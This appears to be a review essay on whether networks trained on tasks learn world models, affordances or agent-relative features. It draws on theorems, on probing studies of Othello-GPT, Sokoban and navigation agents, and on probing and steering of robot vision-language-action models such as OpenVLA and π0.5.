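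An encoder f assigns each observation x one of a finite number of codes. A second network receives the code for the current observation and the code for an observation k steps later, and predicts the first action the agent took in between. The loss is

−log P( a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k )

and among all the encoders that minimise it, AC-State seeks the one with the fewest codes. Without that last condition the encoder could simply copy the image.

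The proof that this works requires strong assumptions. The state must split into an endogenous part s and an exogenous part e that evolve separately, and each observation must reveal both. s must have finitely many values and change deterministically, and the agent must be able to get from any value of s to any other in a bounded number of steps. The agent must also collect its data with a policy that ignores e and explores every part of s.

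First, e evolves in the same way whatever the agent does, so it gives no evidence about which action the agent took, and the best possible predictor needs only s. An encoder can therefore merge observations that share the same s without predicting the action less well. Second, merging observations with different values of s would make its predictions worse, because for any two values there is some starting point from which the likely first action toward each is different. For example, the agent may have to go left to reach one and right to reach the other.

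Lamb and colleagues moved a real robot arm among nine positions for six hours, next to a television, flashing lights, drinking-bird toys and passing people. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the camera image using only the code that their method, AC-State, had learned. It drew the arm in the right place and left the television and lights blank. A version of AC-State that predicted actions only from consecutive observations merged three distant arm positions. In another test, nine agents moved around nine mazes, and AC-State received the actions of one agent. It learned that agent's position and ignored the other eight.

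These experiments recovered the agent's own position, which is neither an affordance nor a property of an object. The theory also covers objects the arm can push around, since their positions are part of s, but it doesn't cover the width of a cup. The robot cannot turn a 9 cm cup into a 5 cm one, so width breaks the assumption that every endogenous value is reachable from every other. If people keep swapping the cups, width varies independently of the robot, but it still isn't exogenous, because it determines whether closing the gripper lifts the cup. AC-State might still learn to encode width or graspability, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

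Training a network to reproduce images has nearly the opposite effect. Lamb and colleagues describe an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, receiving images of a divided motorway. It needs a different code for every arrangement of cars on the far side, even though those cars cannot reach the agent. Video world models also learn by predicting images, so the arguments for discarding detail apply much less to them.

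### More tasks leave fewer acceptable models

The freedom to merge states shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions to the sets Π and V can only rule models out. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, then m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most

|S| ( |S||A| − mk )

free numbers in the transition probabilities. With 10 states and 4 actions, an unconstrained model has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 free numbers. Four policies and five functions leave at most 200, and four policies and ten functions leave none, so only the true dynamics remain.

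For example, suppose the robot that fetches cups has a second task, in which it earns 1 for putting a cup into a holder 6 cm wide. The 5 cm cup is now worth 1 and the 7 cm cup is worth 0, so the faulty model that confused them gives an update of 0 instead of the correct 0.9. A network that plans for both tasks therefore has to distinguish the two cups.

Learning about more policies for the same task may not narrow the possibilities to one model. Grimm and colleagues show that under proper value equivalence, several models can remain even when the set contains every possible policy, because the true values for one reward may never depend on some features. Ruling out these models requires a different reward, or some other function, that depends on those features.

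### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from an agent's abilities instead of its training. They prove that a world model can be recovered from the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent. The term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and covers everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly to mean an estimate, with bounded error, of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

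The environment must be finite, its rules must not change over time, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully, receives a goal and acts deterministically. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

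The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often closing the gripper on a certain cup lifts it, and the true figure is 90%. The robot's goal is to try the grasp 20 times, putting the cup back after each try, and to do one of two things:

- press a red button first, then succeed at most r times;
- press a blue button first, then succeed more than r times.

The first button the agent presses shows which outcome it is more likely to achieve. With r = 17, the probability of more than 17 successes is 68%, so a perfect agent presses blue. With r = 18, the probability of at most 18 successes is 61%, so it presses red. The switch at 18 out of 20 gives an estimated success probability of 0.9. The researcher can repeat this for every state, action and outcome without looking inside the network.

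An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, which makes the estimate less exact. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, that is 0.45 for goals of depth 2, which is almost useless, but it falls to 0.14 at depth 11 and 0.045 at depth 101. A second theorem shows that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal while its behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, since it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

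Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly or cannot see the whole state, provided δ is below ½. Cifuentes points out that the extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. An agent that can't tell whether it has achieved a goal must still know the odds to choose well at the start. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For a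 robot, it could therefore matter whether success means that the cup is in the gripper or that the camera image looks as if it is.

The recovered model, P(s′ | s, a), gives the consequences of this agent's actions with this agent's body. It is therefore partly a model of the body, so these results favour agent-independent content less clearly than the agent's need to know how its world works might suggest. We can work out affordances from the model, as we can from any world model. It needn't contain the width of a cup, because the theorem treats states as labels and only requires the right probabilities of moving between them.

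### Partial models of afforded actions

Khetarpal and colleagues' 2026 paper on partial world models adapts the proof to cover only afforded actions. Actions in the paper are whole stretches of behaviour, such as "pick up the orange block". The paper also weakens the requirement on the agent's performance. The agent's chance of completing a task may fall short of the best achievable chance by up to ζ, and it may do worse on a fraction of tasks up to δ, which here is a share of tasks rather than a failure rate on each one. The agent must again be deterministic and able to get from any state to any other, and at least one state must afford it two or more actions.

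Theorem 1 then holds that the agent's policy encodes an estimate P̂ of the outcome probabilities P for every state and action in the affordance set, such that

P( |P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ)

with φ = ½√( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√( δ(1 − δ) ). Here ε is any margin above zero. For n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, φ is about 0.055 and ρ about 0.2. With a margin of 0.05, the chance that an estimate is off by more than 0.105 is below 1 in 2,500.

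The method uses the same series of bets, but the agent may now give a few wrong answers, pressing red where it should press blue. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore find the single switching point that conflicts with the fewest answers. Wrong answers can move that point only if many of them occur close together, and the probability of this decreases exponentially with the distance it moves.

Of these theorems, this one comes closest to predicting affordance content, but it has two limits. First, the researcher specifies which actions are afforded, and the proof shows only that the agent's policy encodes what those actions do. It doesn't show that the network marks them as afforded or separates them from other actions. Second, the theorem allows the agent to be ignorant of what other actions do but doesn't require it, so an agent might also know what happens when it closes its hand on empty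 air.

For many afforded actions, though, the partial model contains little information beyond the affordance. If the tolerance is 0.1, someone who knows only that a grasp is afforded already knows its success rate to within 0.1.

The paper's second theorem concerns one reason to use affordances, which is that they can shorten search. If a task needs one particular sequence of five actions and there are 20 to choose from at each step, random search takes 20⁵ = 3.2 million attempts on average. If only three actions are afforded at each step, it takes 243. But if the afforded set omits a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded actions a small probability, and prove that an adaptive version of this scheme needs only a modest factor more search than the best fixed choice.

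Their experiment tests the search, not the first theorem. In a simulated tabletop task, a pretrained language model received a text description of some blocks and had to help plan how to move them close together. In one condition, it predicted the result of any action the search proposed. In the other, it first listed the afforded actions, guided by written rules (for example, a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it), and the search considered only those actions.

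With three blocks, the unrestricted search never reached a reward within its four simulations. The restricted search reached one after 2.75 simulations on average, and its plans finished the task in about five steps. When a program supplied perfectly accurate affordances, the plans took two steps. With seven blocks, plans from the restricted search earned an average reward of 0.21 when carried out, compared with −0.84 for the unrestricted search. Each figure is an average of only four runs.

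People wrote the rules for what makes a block movable and put them in the prompt. Nobody probed the language model's activity or recovered a model from a trained robot policy. The experiment therefore shows that affordances are useful to a planner, but not that a network learns to represent them.

### From many affordances to one width

All these theorems concern what information a network must carry, not how the network stores it. Richens and colleagues recover each probability by running the agent on a series of goals. Each run has to produce only one answer, red or blue, so the full probability need not appear in the network's activity at any one moment. It could be spread across the weights, in which case a linear probe might fail to find a model that the theorem guarantees exists.

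A linear probe can also read width from a network that stores only which tasks are possible. Suppose cups are between 4 and 12 cm wide, and a robot has seven tasks, each possible only for cups narrower than a certain limit. The limits run from 5 to 11 cm in steps of 1 cm. To do all seven tasks well, the robot needs to know which are possible with the cup in front of it. Its network could store this as seven yes-or-no answers, without storing width. But the number of tasks ruled out gives the width to within a centimetre, and a linear probe can add up the answers. By the same arithmetic as for a single gripper, the probe would read width with an R² of 1 − 1/64 = 0.98, compared with 0.75 for one yes-or-no signal with its limit at 8 cm.

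So as the number of tasks grows, the information in the affordances approaches the information in the object property, and both accounts predict a better width score. An intervention could still distinguish the two accounts. If the network stores seven answers, switching one of them should change the robot's behaviour in only one task. If it stores a single width, changing that width from 5.5 to 8.5 cm should make the robot abandon all three tasks with limits of 6, 7 and 8 cm.

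The theorems predict that a network trained on one rewarded task with one body can discard the most information about what an object is like, and that it can discard less as its goals become more varied and require longer sequences of steps. Most tabletop instructions, such as "put the cup on the shelf", involve only a few steps, so the theorems guarantee only a very rough model. To test the prediction, researchers could train one copy of a network on a single task and another on many, then compare how finely each distinguishes equally graspable cups.

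Varying the body should have a similar effect, although none of these theorems covers it directly, because each assumes that the consequences of an action stay fixed. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Combining this with their own result, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A new gripper is a change of this kind, and each opening size sets a new limit on which cups fit. A robot that had to work with grippers of many sizes would need to know a cup's width quite precisely, even if its only task were picking up cups.

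## What do networks trained on games and navigation represent?

Board games suit this question because a program can work out from the rules exactly which discs are on the board, whose they are and which squares are playable in any position. Researchers can then probe a network for each of these separately. They have studied one Othello network especially closely.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict only the next move, using lists of moves from 20 million random games. It never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction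 was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without one of the four opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict, from the activations of the network, nicknamed Othello-GPT, whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. They concluded that the network represented the state of the board in a non-linear form.

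They also changed the network's activity until the non-linear probe decoded a different disc on one square, and the predicted moves mostly matched the legal moves on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the network averaged 0.18 errors per position (legal moves missed plus illegal moves predicted), compared with 1.76 without the edit.

The non-linear form turned out to be a product of the labels. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes a neuron that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. The network predicts moves for both sides, so the two colours swap roles every turn. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*,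 therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, up from about 75% with the old ones. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score close to 75%.

### Why colour is not linear

Let a disc's colour be c, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc belongs to the player about to move if c and t have the same sign, so ownership is m = c × t. The network stores m, and multiplying it by t gives the colour, since c = m × t.

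A linear probe cannot multiply, even if the network also stores t. Its output for a disc would be

a·m + b·t + k

and it would have to be positive for black discs, which occur when m and t are both 1 or both −1. Adding those two outputs gives 2k, so k must be positive. It would also have to be negative for white discs, which occur when m and t have opposite signs. Adding those two outputs also gives 2k, so k must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication, and Nanda suspects that this is what Li and colleagues' probes had learned to do. A linear colour probe also works almost perfectly if it is trained only on the positions where the same side is to move.

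"Mine" is an agent-relative property. Researchers could detect this in Othello because the network predicts moves for both black and white, so the agent changes while the scene stays fixed, just as when a robot gets a second gripper. If the network had predicted only black's moves, "mine" and "black" would have been the same label, and no probe could have distinguished them.

The network also represents some facts that are the same for both players. One is whether a square is empty, which a linear probe could read with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear signal for the discs that had just been captured. The agent-relative form appears where the rules require it, since a player who knows which discs are "mine" and "yours" can work out the legal moves without knowing which side is black or white.

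### From discs to playable squares

In Othello, the affordance is a playable square, and which squares are playable depends on whose turn it is. Othello-GPT was trained on games in which every legal move was equally likely, so the best prediction gives each one the same probability. The network therefore has to represent playable squares by its last layer, and finding them near the output is no more surprising than finding a planned action near the output of a robot policy. Finding that it represents the discs is more informative, because the training task did not directly require it to.

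Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for one square to the network's activity at every layer, which should turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. When checked against the board with that disc flipped, the network's predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. So the network uses disc ownership to determine which squares are playable.

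One neuron may show part of that calculation. After finding the "mine" and "yours" directions, Nanda reinterpreted the neuron that had seemed to switch colours. It appears to respond when one square is empty, the next square along the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one beyond that holds the player's own. Under the rules of Othello, the player can then move to the empty square. If so, the neuron represents one way that one move becomes possible, but this is a single example and Nanda did not test it thoroughly.

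The order sometimes reverses later in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's predictions matched the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions sometimes matched at an earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be playable, so the network may be able to use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by certain discs. Editing a disc in these late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to have two ways of computing the affordance, one that uses the full board and a quicker one that doesn't.

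Li and colleagues also trained a copy on about 140,000 championship games, in which people were trying to win. Its predictions mix affordances with plans because they have to favour the moves a strong player would choose. Li and colleagues measured how much each disc influenced a prediction. The network trained on random games relied almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal, while the championship network also relied on many others.

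### Turns, habits and larger models

Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, retrained the network and probed it for whose turn it was. Counting moves doesn't always reveal the turn, because a player with no legal move has to pass. Linear probes found it with over 99% accuracy. Baldwin then reversed the turn in the activity of an early layer, and the following layers rebuilt the board with most of the ownership labels swapped. In one example, the network predicted the other player's legal moves, along with two illegal ones. Changing whose turn the network represented, while keeping the input moves the same, therefore changed both the agent-relative properties (ownership) and the affordances (legal moves).

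In another experiment, Baldwin made each player prefer one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A probe could read the preferred corner with 99% accuracy from a network trained on these games. A probe could also read it with 93% accuracy from a network trained only on unbiased games, because a player who favours a corner leaves more discs there.

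A player's preferred corner helps predict which legal move they will choose, so it belongs with planned actions. It is not an affordance, because players with different habits have the same legal moves in the same position. By editing this preference in the network, Baldwin could make a move near a different corner the top prediction, but the previous top move stayed more likely than the other legal moves, and stronger edits made the predictions incoherent. The edits also disturbed the network's representation of the board, so the probe's direction probably captured information about the discs as well as the player's habits.

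Yuan and Søgaard repeated the basic task with seven language models, some with around 7 billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, each model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. They then fitted a linear map from one model's last layer to another's and found that the mapped activity was often very similar to the second model's own, with a cosine similarity of 93% for GPT-2 and BART on random games.

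Yuan and Søgaard take this as strong evidence that the models learn the same representation of the board. But the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions were illegal in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of random-game positions. Their last layers could also be similar because the models predict similar next moves. Yuan and Søgaard did not compare labelling discs "mine" with labelling them "black", so the evidence that networks represent discs relative to the player still comes from the small networks.

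### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and reward, without a separate world model. Its network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

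Bush and colleagues probed for two labels on each square. One is the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. They used "1×1" probes, which read only the square's own 32 numbers, and "3×3" probes, which also read the numbers for its neighbours. For comparison, they trained the same probes on the raw board.

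The table gives the scores for the network's second layer. For each label, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The scores average F1 over the five labels, so a probe can't do well by always predicting "never".

| What the probe reads | Agent's direction onto the square | Box's direction off the square |
|---|---|---|
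| Network, 1×1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Network, 3×3 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, 1×1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3×3 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Letting a probe also read the neighbouring squares helps a lot when it reads the raw board, but very little when it reads the network's activity. The activity for each square therefore already contains the information the network needs about that square. Probes for which way the agent will leave a square did somewhat worse, perhaps because the agent pushes a box by stepping onto the box's square.

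These labels describe planned actions. A box in the open may afford pushes in all four directions, but its square is labeled only with the direction in which the agent will push it. Most squares that the agent could walk onto are labeled "never" because it has no reason to go there. Bush and colleagues could assign the labels only after watching the agent finish the episode, but the possible pushes could be worked out from the board alone.

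The decoded arrows also change while the affordances stay the same. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation on the same board. Over those rounds, the probes predicted the agent's later moves more accurately. In some puzzles, the arrows first traced a route that would not work, then shifted to a longer one that would. The network may have to compute which pushes are possible in order to reject a route, but the probes did not test for that information.

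To test whether the arrows control behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the "never" direction to the activity for squares on the short route, and an arrow at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels when they edited the third layer, compared with 27.8% when the added directions were random. Similar edits made it push a box the long way round in 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1% for random directions. These results show that the network uses the signals, but do not by themselves show that the signals are plans. An agent that wrongly represented the short route as blocked would also go the long way, but the labels rule out that explanation.

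The plan has an agent-independent layout, since each arrow is attached to a square of the board. Bush and colleagues also looked for a plan stored as a list of upcoming actions, up to ten steps ahead. Probes for those actions did only slightly better on the network's activations than on the raw board.

Results were less clear in Mini PacMan, where an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues found little sign of the movement label that had worked in Sokoban, but had more success after limiting it to the next 16 steps. A 1×1 probe could predict whether the agent would visit a square within those steps, but predicting the direction required a 3×3 probe. The scores were fairly low, and Bush and colleagues suspect that their labels only correlate with the real plan, because the agent seems to plan as far as some target rather than for a fixed number of steps. These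 labels also describe planned actions rather than affordances. The game has an affordance that changes with the agent's condition, since the agent can eat ghosts for 20 turns after it swallows a power pill, but the probes did not test for it.

### Maps and directions

An agent travelling to a destination could represent the destination's location on a map, which is agent-independent, or its direction from the agent, which is agent-relative. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, looked for both in agents they trained to travel through London, Paris and New York using Google Street View photographs. The agent received each goal as a set of distances from the goal to fixed landmarks. These distances stay the same wherever the agent is.

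One part of the network received this description and the images, and passed a compressed signal to a second part that chose the turns. Mirowski and colleagues hoped that the first part would convert the map position into directions. They trained small non-linear decoders on its activity and recovered noisy estimates of the agent's position and the goal's position. The decoder for the direction to the goal was wrong by about 60° on average, compared with 90° for guessing.

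This part of the network therefore carried some agent-relative information, but it did not accurately represent the direction to the goal. The presence of the goal's map position is weak evidence of learning because the network received that position as an input. Training also included a separate task of predicting which way the agent was facing, one of the quantities needed to calculate the goal's direction relative to the agent. Neither a map position nor a direction is an affordance. An affordance in this environment would be whether the agent can move forward, which requires a street to continue within its view.

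*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents that sense only their own movement and have to reach a point given by its distance along two axes. They succeeded about 95% of the time in buildings they had never encountered, using memories of roughly the last 1,000 steps. They followed walls and took shortcuts, and their networks contained maps of the surroundings and neurons that detected collisions.

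The maps were selective and depended on the task, as the theorems about discarding unneeded information would suggest. They are also hard to classify as representing either affordances or agent-independent properties. An agent that learns about walls only by failing to move forward learns where its own body can go, but if its body never changes, a map of those places is identical to a map of the open floor. A collision signal differs from both maps because it records that a movement failed, not which movements are possible.

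### Absolute and relative inputs

Researchers can also choose the form of the information before training starts. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave agents a list of the objects in a game with either absolute or relative coordinates. They computed the relative coordinates by choosing an anchor object, usually the player's character, and applying the same subtraction and rotation that gives a cup's egocentric coordinates, with the anchor in place of the robot. They treated velocities similarly. In the Atari games the anchor has no heading, so only the subtraction is needed. In their example from the game Asterix, a cauldron at (1, 5) with the player at (1, 0) has relative coordinates (0, 5), and so does a cauldron at (3, 9) with the player at (3, 4). With absolute coordinates, the agent has to learn separately that these two situations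 call for the same move.

Across 13 Atari games, relative coordinates raised a transformer's score from 0.54 to 1.10 and a simpler network's from 0.62 to 0.77, where 1 is about human level. When Derstroff and colleagues shifted the whole scene across the screen, the transformer with absolute coordinates lost about half its score, while the one with relative coordinates was almost unaffected, because the subtraction used to compute them cancels any shift.

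These experiments changed the networks' inputs and did not probe what the networks learned. They show that agent-relative inputs make some tasks easier, but not that a network will learn agent-relative features on its own. The transformer given absolute coordinates had the information needed for the subtraction, so its low score suggests that it did not learn to do it reliably.

The best anchor was not always the agent. Derstroff and colleagues used the ball as the anchor in a simulation of table football, where each side controls eleven figures. The transformer with absolute coordinates scored 73 of the 50,000 goals in its matches against the relative version. The researchers also compared anchors in Tag, a game in which the agent chases a target among moving distractors. The agent made 22.4 catches per episode with itself as the anchor, 20.7 with the target, 1.4 with a fixed landmark and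 0.7 with a distractor. With absolute coordinates, it made 1.8.

A fixed landmark protects the agent from shifts of the whole scene as well as the player does, so this protection can't explain the high scores. The two successful anchors both give the agent the displacement between player and target directly. But this displacement is not an affordance, because whether the player can catch the target also depends on how fast each can move.

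## What can be read out of robot policies?

A short program can list every legal move in an Othello position, including moves that nobody plays. Researchers who probe VLAs have no such list of the actions a robot could take at a table covered in bowls, so they have mostly used labels that are easy to record: where the objects are, where the arm is and what the robot does next. Much of this work concerns OpenVLA, an openly available VLA with 7 billion parameters that outputs each movement as a series of tokens, as a language model outputs words. Most of the rest concerns Physical Intelligence's π0.5, in which a separate part of the network, the action expert, turns the vision-language model's activity into continuous movements.

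### Bowls, plates and next steps

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) probed OpenVLA for both objects and actions. They ran it on ten simulated tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a widely used robot benchmark. In each task, the robot is told to put a particular black bowl on a plate, such as the one "next to the ramekin". Lu and colleagues collected five successful runs per task, recorded the activity at all 33 layers, and wrote programs to assign object and action labels to every moment of each run. They then trained two linear probes per layer, one on each set of labels.

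The object labels covered whether one thing was on, inside, behind or to the left of another, and whether a container was open. "On", "inside" and "open" are agent-independent. "Left of" depends on a viewpoint, but the robot's base and the main camera don't move in these tasks, so the label is the same whether "left" is defined relative to the robot or to the room.

The two action labels were "grasped" and "should move towards". "Grasped" is agent-relative, since it records that the bowl is in the gripper now. "Should move towards" gives the next sub-goal. Because every run was successful, the robot always did what it should do next, so this label describes a planned action. Neither label covers a bowl that the robot could grasp but leaves alone.

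Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers for both object and action labels. Lu and colleagues had expected object labels to be easiest to read in early layers and action labels in later ones, but they did not find this. They attribute the result to the low variety of the tasks. Everything except the two black bowls starts in the same place each time, and the robot always carries one of the bowls to the plate.

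The same lack of variety makes the high scores hard to interpret. Someone who knew only the instruction and the robot's progress could fill in most of the labels, since the bowl starts next to the ramekin, moves to the gripper and ends up on the plate. Lu and colleagues kept each run entirely in either the training set or the test set, but runs of the same task could appear in both. A probe could therefore learn to recognise the task and the stage, then recall the layout that goes with them.

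Label imbalance is another difficulty. Lu and colleagues dropped labels that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but did no further balancing. A probe that always predicts "no" would therefore score 0.96 on a label that is true in 4% of frames. They report no such baseline. Later layers do seem to add information, because scores were clearly lower at the very first layer, where a probe could also have defaulted to the more common answer. The added information may be only about the task and its stage.

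### The arm's position and its next movement

Buurmeijer and colleagues compared four VLAs: OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. They tested OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot recordings, and the other three on LIBERO and on DROID, another collection of real-robot recordings. Their labels described only the robot. The "state" labels were the position and orientation of the end of the arm and whether the gripper was open. The "action" labels were the commanded changes in each.

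States were easier to read than actions in every combination of model and dataset. Buurmeijer and colleagues report results from the best layer for each quantity. R² was 0.81–1.00 for the arm's position and 0.53–0.99 for its orientation, but much lower for the corresponding movements. Probes detected almost perfectly whether the gripper was open, but predicted the command to open or close it less consistently.

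A high score for the arm's position is expected in a model that receives readings from the arm as input. OpenVLA received only one image and the instruction, so it had to infer the position from the image. In both cases the label is a body state, which is not one of the four kinds of content that matter here.

The low scores for actions are more informative, because a policy must represent its planned action somewhere. Buurmeijer and colleagues averaged the activity over all tokens and left out the action experts of π0 and π0.5. In the models that output tokens, they recorded the activity before the first action token. So the probes had no access to the computation nearest the output. Failing to find "graspable" with this set-up would therefore be weak evidence that the policy does not represent graspability.

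Movements were also about a third harder to decode on DROID than on LIBERO, although states were not. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest this is because LIBERO's demonstrations follow such a rigid pattern that the arm's current position nearly determines its next movement, whereas people steered the DROID robots in many different ways. If so, a probe trained on LIBERO to read the next movement may partly be reading the arm's position.

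### Steering speed, height and grip

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found features in VLAs without training any probes. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The weights fᵢ(x) depend on the input x, but the value vectors wᵢ do not. Each wᵢ has the same form as the network's final output, so one can convert it directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the highest-scoring tokens are words such as "fast" and "quick", the vector is named "fast".

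Robot training taught OpenVLA and π0 to output only movements, but many of their value vectors still favoured groups of related words. Häon and colleagues sampled ten vectors from each layer of π0 and of the vision-language model it came from, and found a recognisable theme in about the same share of vectors from each model. Tokens for movements appeared among the top tokens at every layer and were most common at the last. This agrees with Lu and colleagues, who did not find a pattern of objects in early layers and actions in late ones.

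Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA by picking 10 or 20 value vectors with a common theme and fixing their weights at a constant. Across ten LIBERO tasks, the arm moved 28% further on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones. Fixing "up" vectors in the later layers displaced the arm about twelve times as far as fixing them in the earlier layers.

Speed and height are properties of the planned action. A cup can be carried slowly or quickly, low or high, and the edit changes how the robot carries it.

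Buurmeijer and colleagues also use their probes to steer the plan. They choose a permitted range for some quantity, such as a lift of at most 10 cm while the robot carries an object. At each step the probe reads the lift from the network's activity. If the reading is 14 cm, the controller adds just enough of the probe's direction to every token to bring it down to 10 cm. If the reading is 8 cm, the controller does nothing. A fixed push that lowered every reading by 4 cm would leave an 18 cm reading out of range and needlessly lower an 8 cm one.

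In simulation, the controller kept lifts within bounds far more often than prompting did. Häon and colleagues' method met the 10 cm upper limit in about 74% of runs but never met a 20 cm lower limit. The researchers then used π0.5 to test choices between two grasps or two objects, first in simulation and then on a real arm. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot made the preferred choice.

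| Preferred choice | Unmodified | Prompting | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by the base, not the top (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Coffee mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The mug shows most clearly that the controller edits the robot's plan. The unmodified robot took the mug by the rim in 86% of runs and by the handle in the rest, and the robot picked up the mug successfully under every method, so both grasps were always possible. A probe for affordances should therefore register the handle as graspable even in a run where the robot is about to use the rim. Buurmeijer and colleagues' probe is trained to tell rim runs from handle runs, so its output has to change with the grasp the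 robot is about to use.

Each of these edits targets one quantity. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used probes as well as a less targeted method, injecting activity from one task into another.

### Predicting the next scene

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether OpenVLA carries information about how the scene will change. They did not probe for the current scene, since the camera image already supplies it. Instead, they averaged the image embeddings (the lists of numbers that encode the picture as it enters the language model) and subtracted the present average from a later one:

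Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

They then trained probes to predict this difference from the activity at time t, for gaps K of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. The data came from 400 LIBERO episodes.

Depending on the group of tasks, the best probes reached an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for a gap of one step and 0.52 to 0.67 for a gap of 30. Linear probes did at least as well as nonlinear ones in nearly every comparison, and probes on the network's middle layers did better than probes given only the current embedding. This second advantage was much smaller in an early version of OpenVLA. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has learned an internal world model.

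Molinari and colleagues predicted changes that OpenVLA itself was about to cause. If s is the scene, π(s) is the movement the policy chooses and f is the physics of the world, then the next scene is f(s, π(s)). For each scene, the data contain the result of only one movement. They make this point in their theoretical section, which describes the dynamics under a fixed policy.

If the arm is about to move 3 cm to the left, the picture will change in much the same way whatever is on the table, because most of what moves is the arm. A probe that reads the planned movement can therefore predict much of the change without any information about how objects respond. The comparison with the current embedding doesn't rule this out. The embedding is computed before the policy's plan, while the middle layers may already contain part of that plan, so a probe on those layers should predict the change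 better even if OpenVLA encodes nothing about physics.

Scores at long gaps are also hard to interpret because most runs of a LIBERO task follow the same course. A probe that can identify the task and how far the run has progressed can estimate what the table will look like 30 steps later. Molinari and colleagues instead say that scores are better at long gaps because noise dominates the small changes between neighbouring frames.

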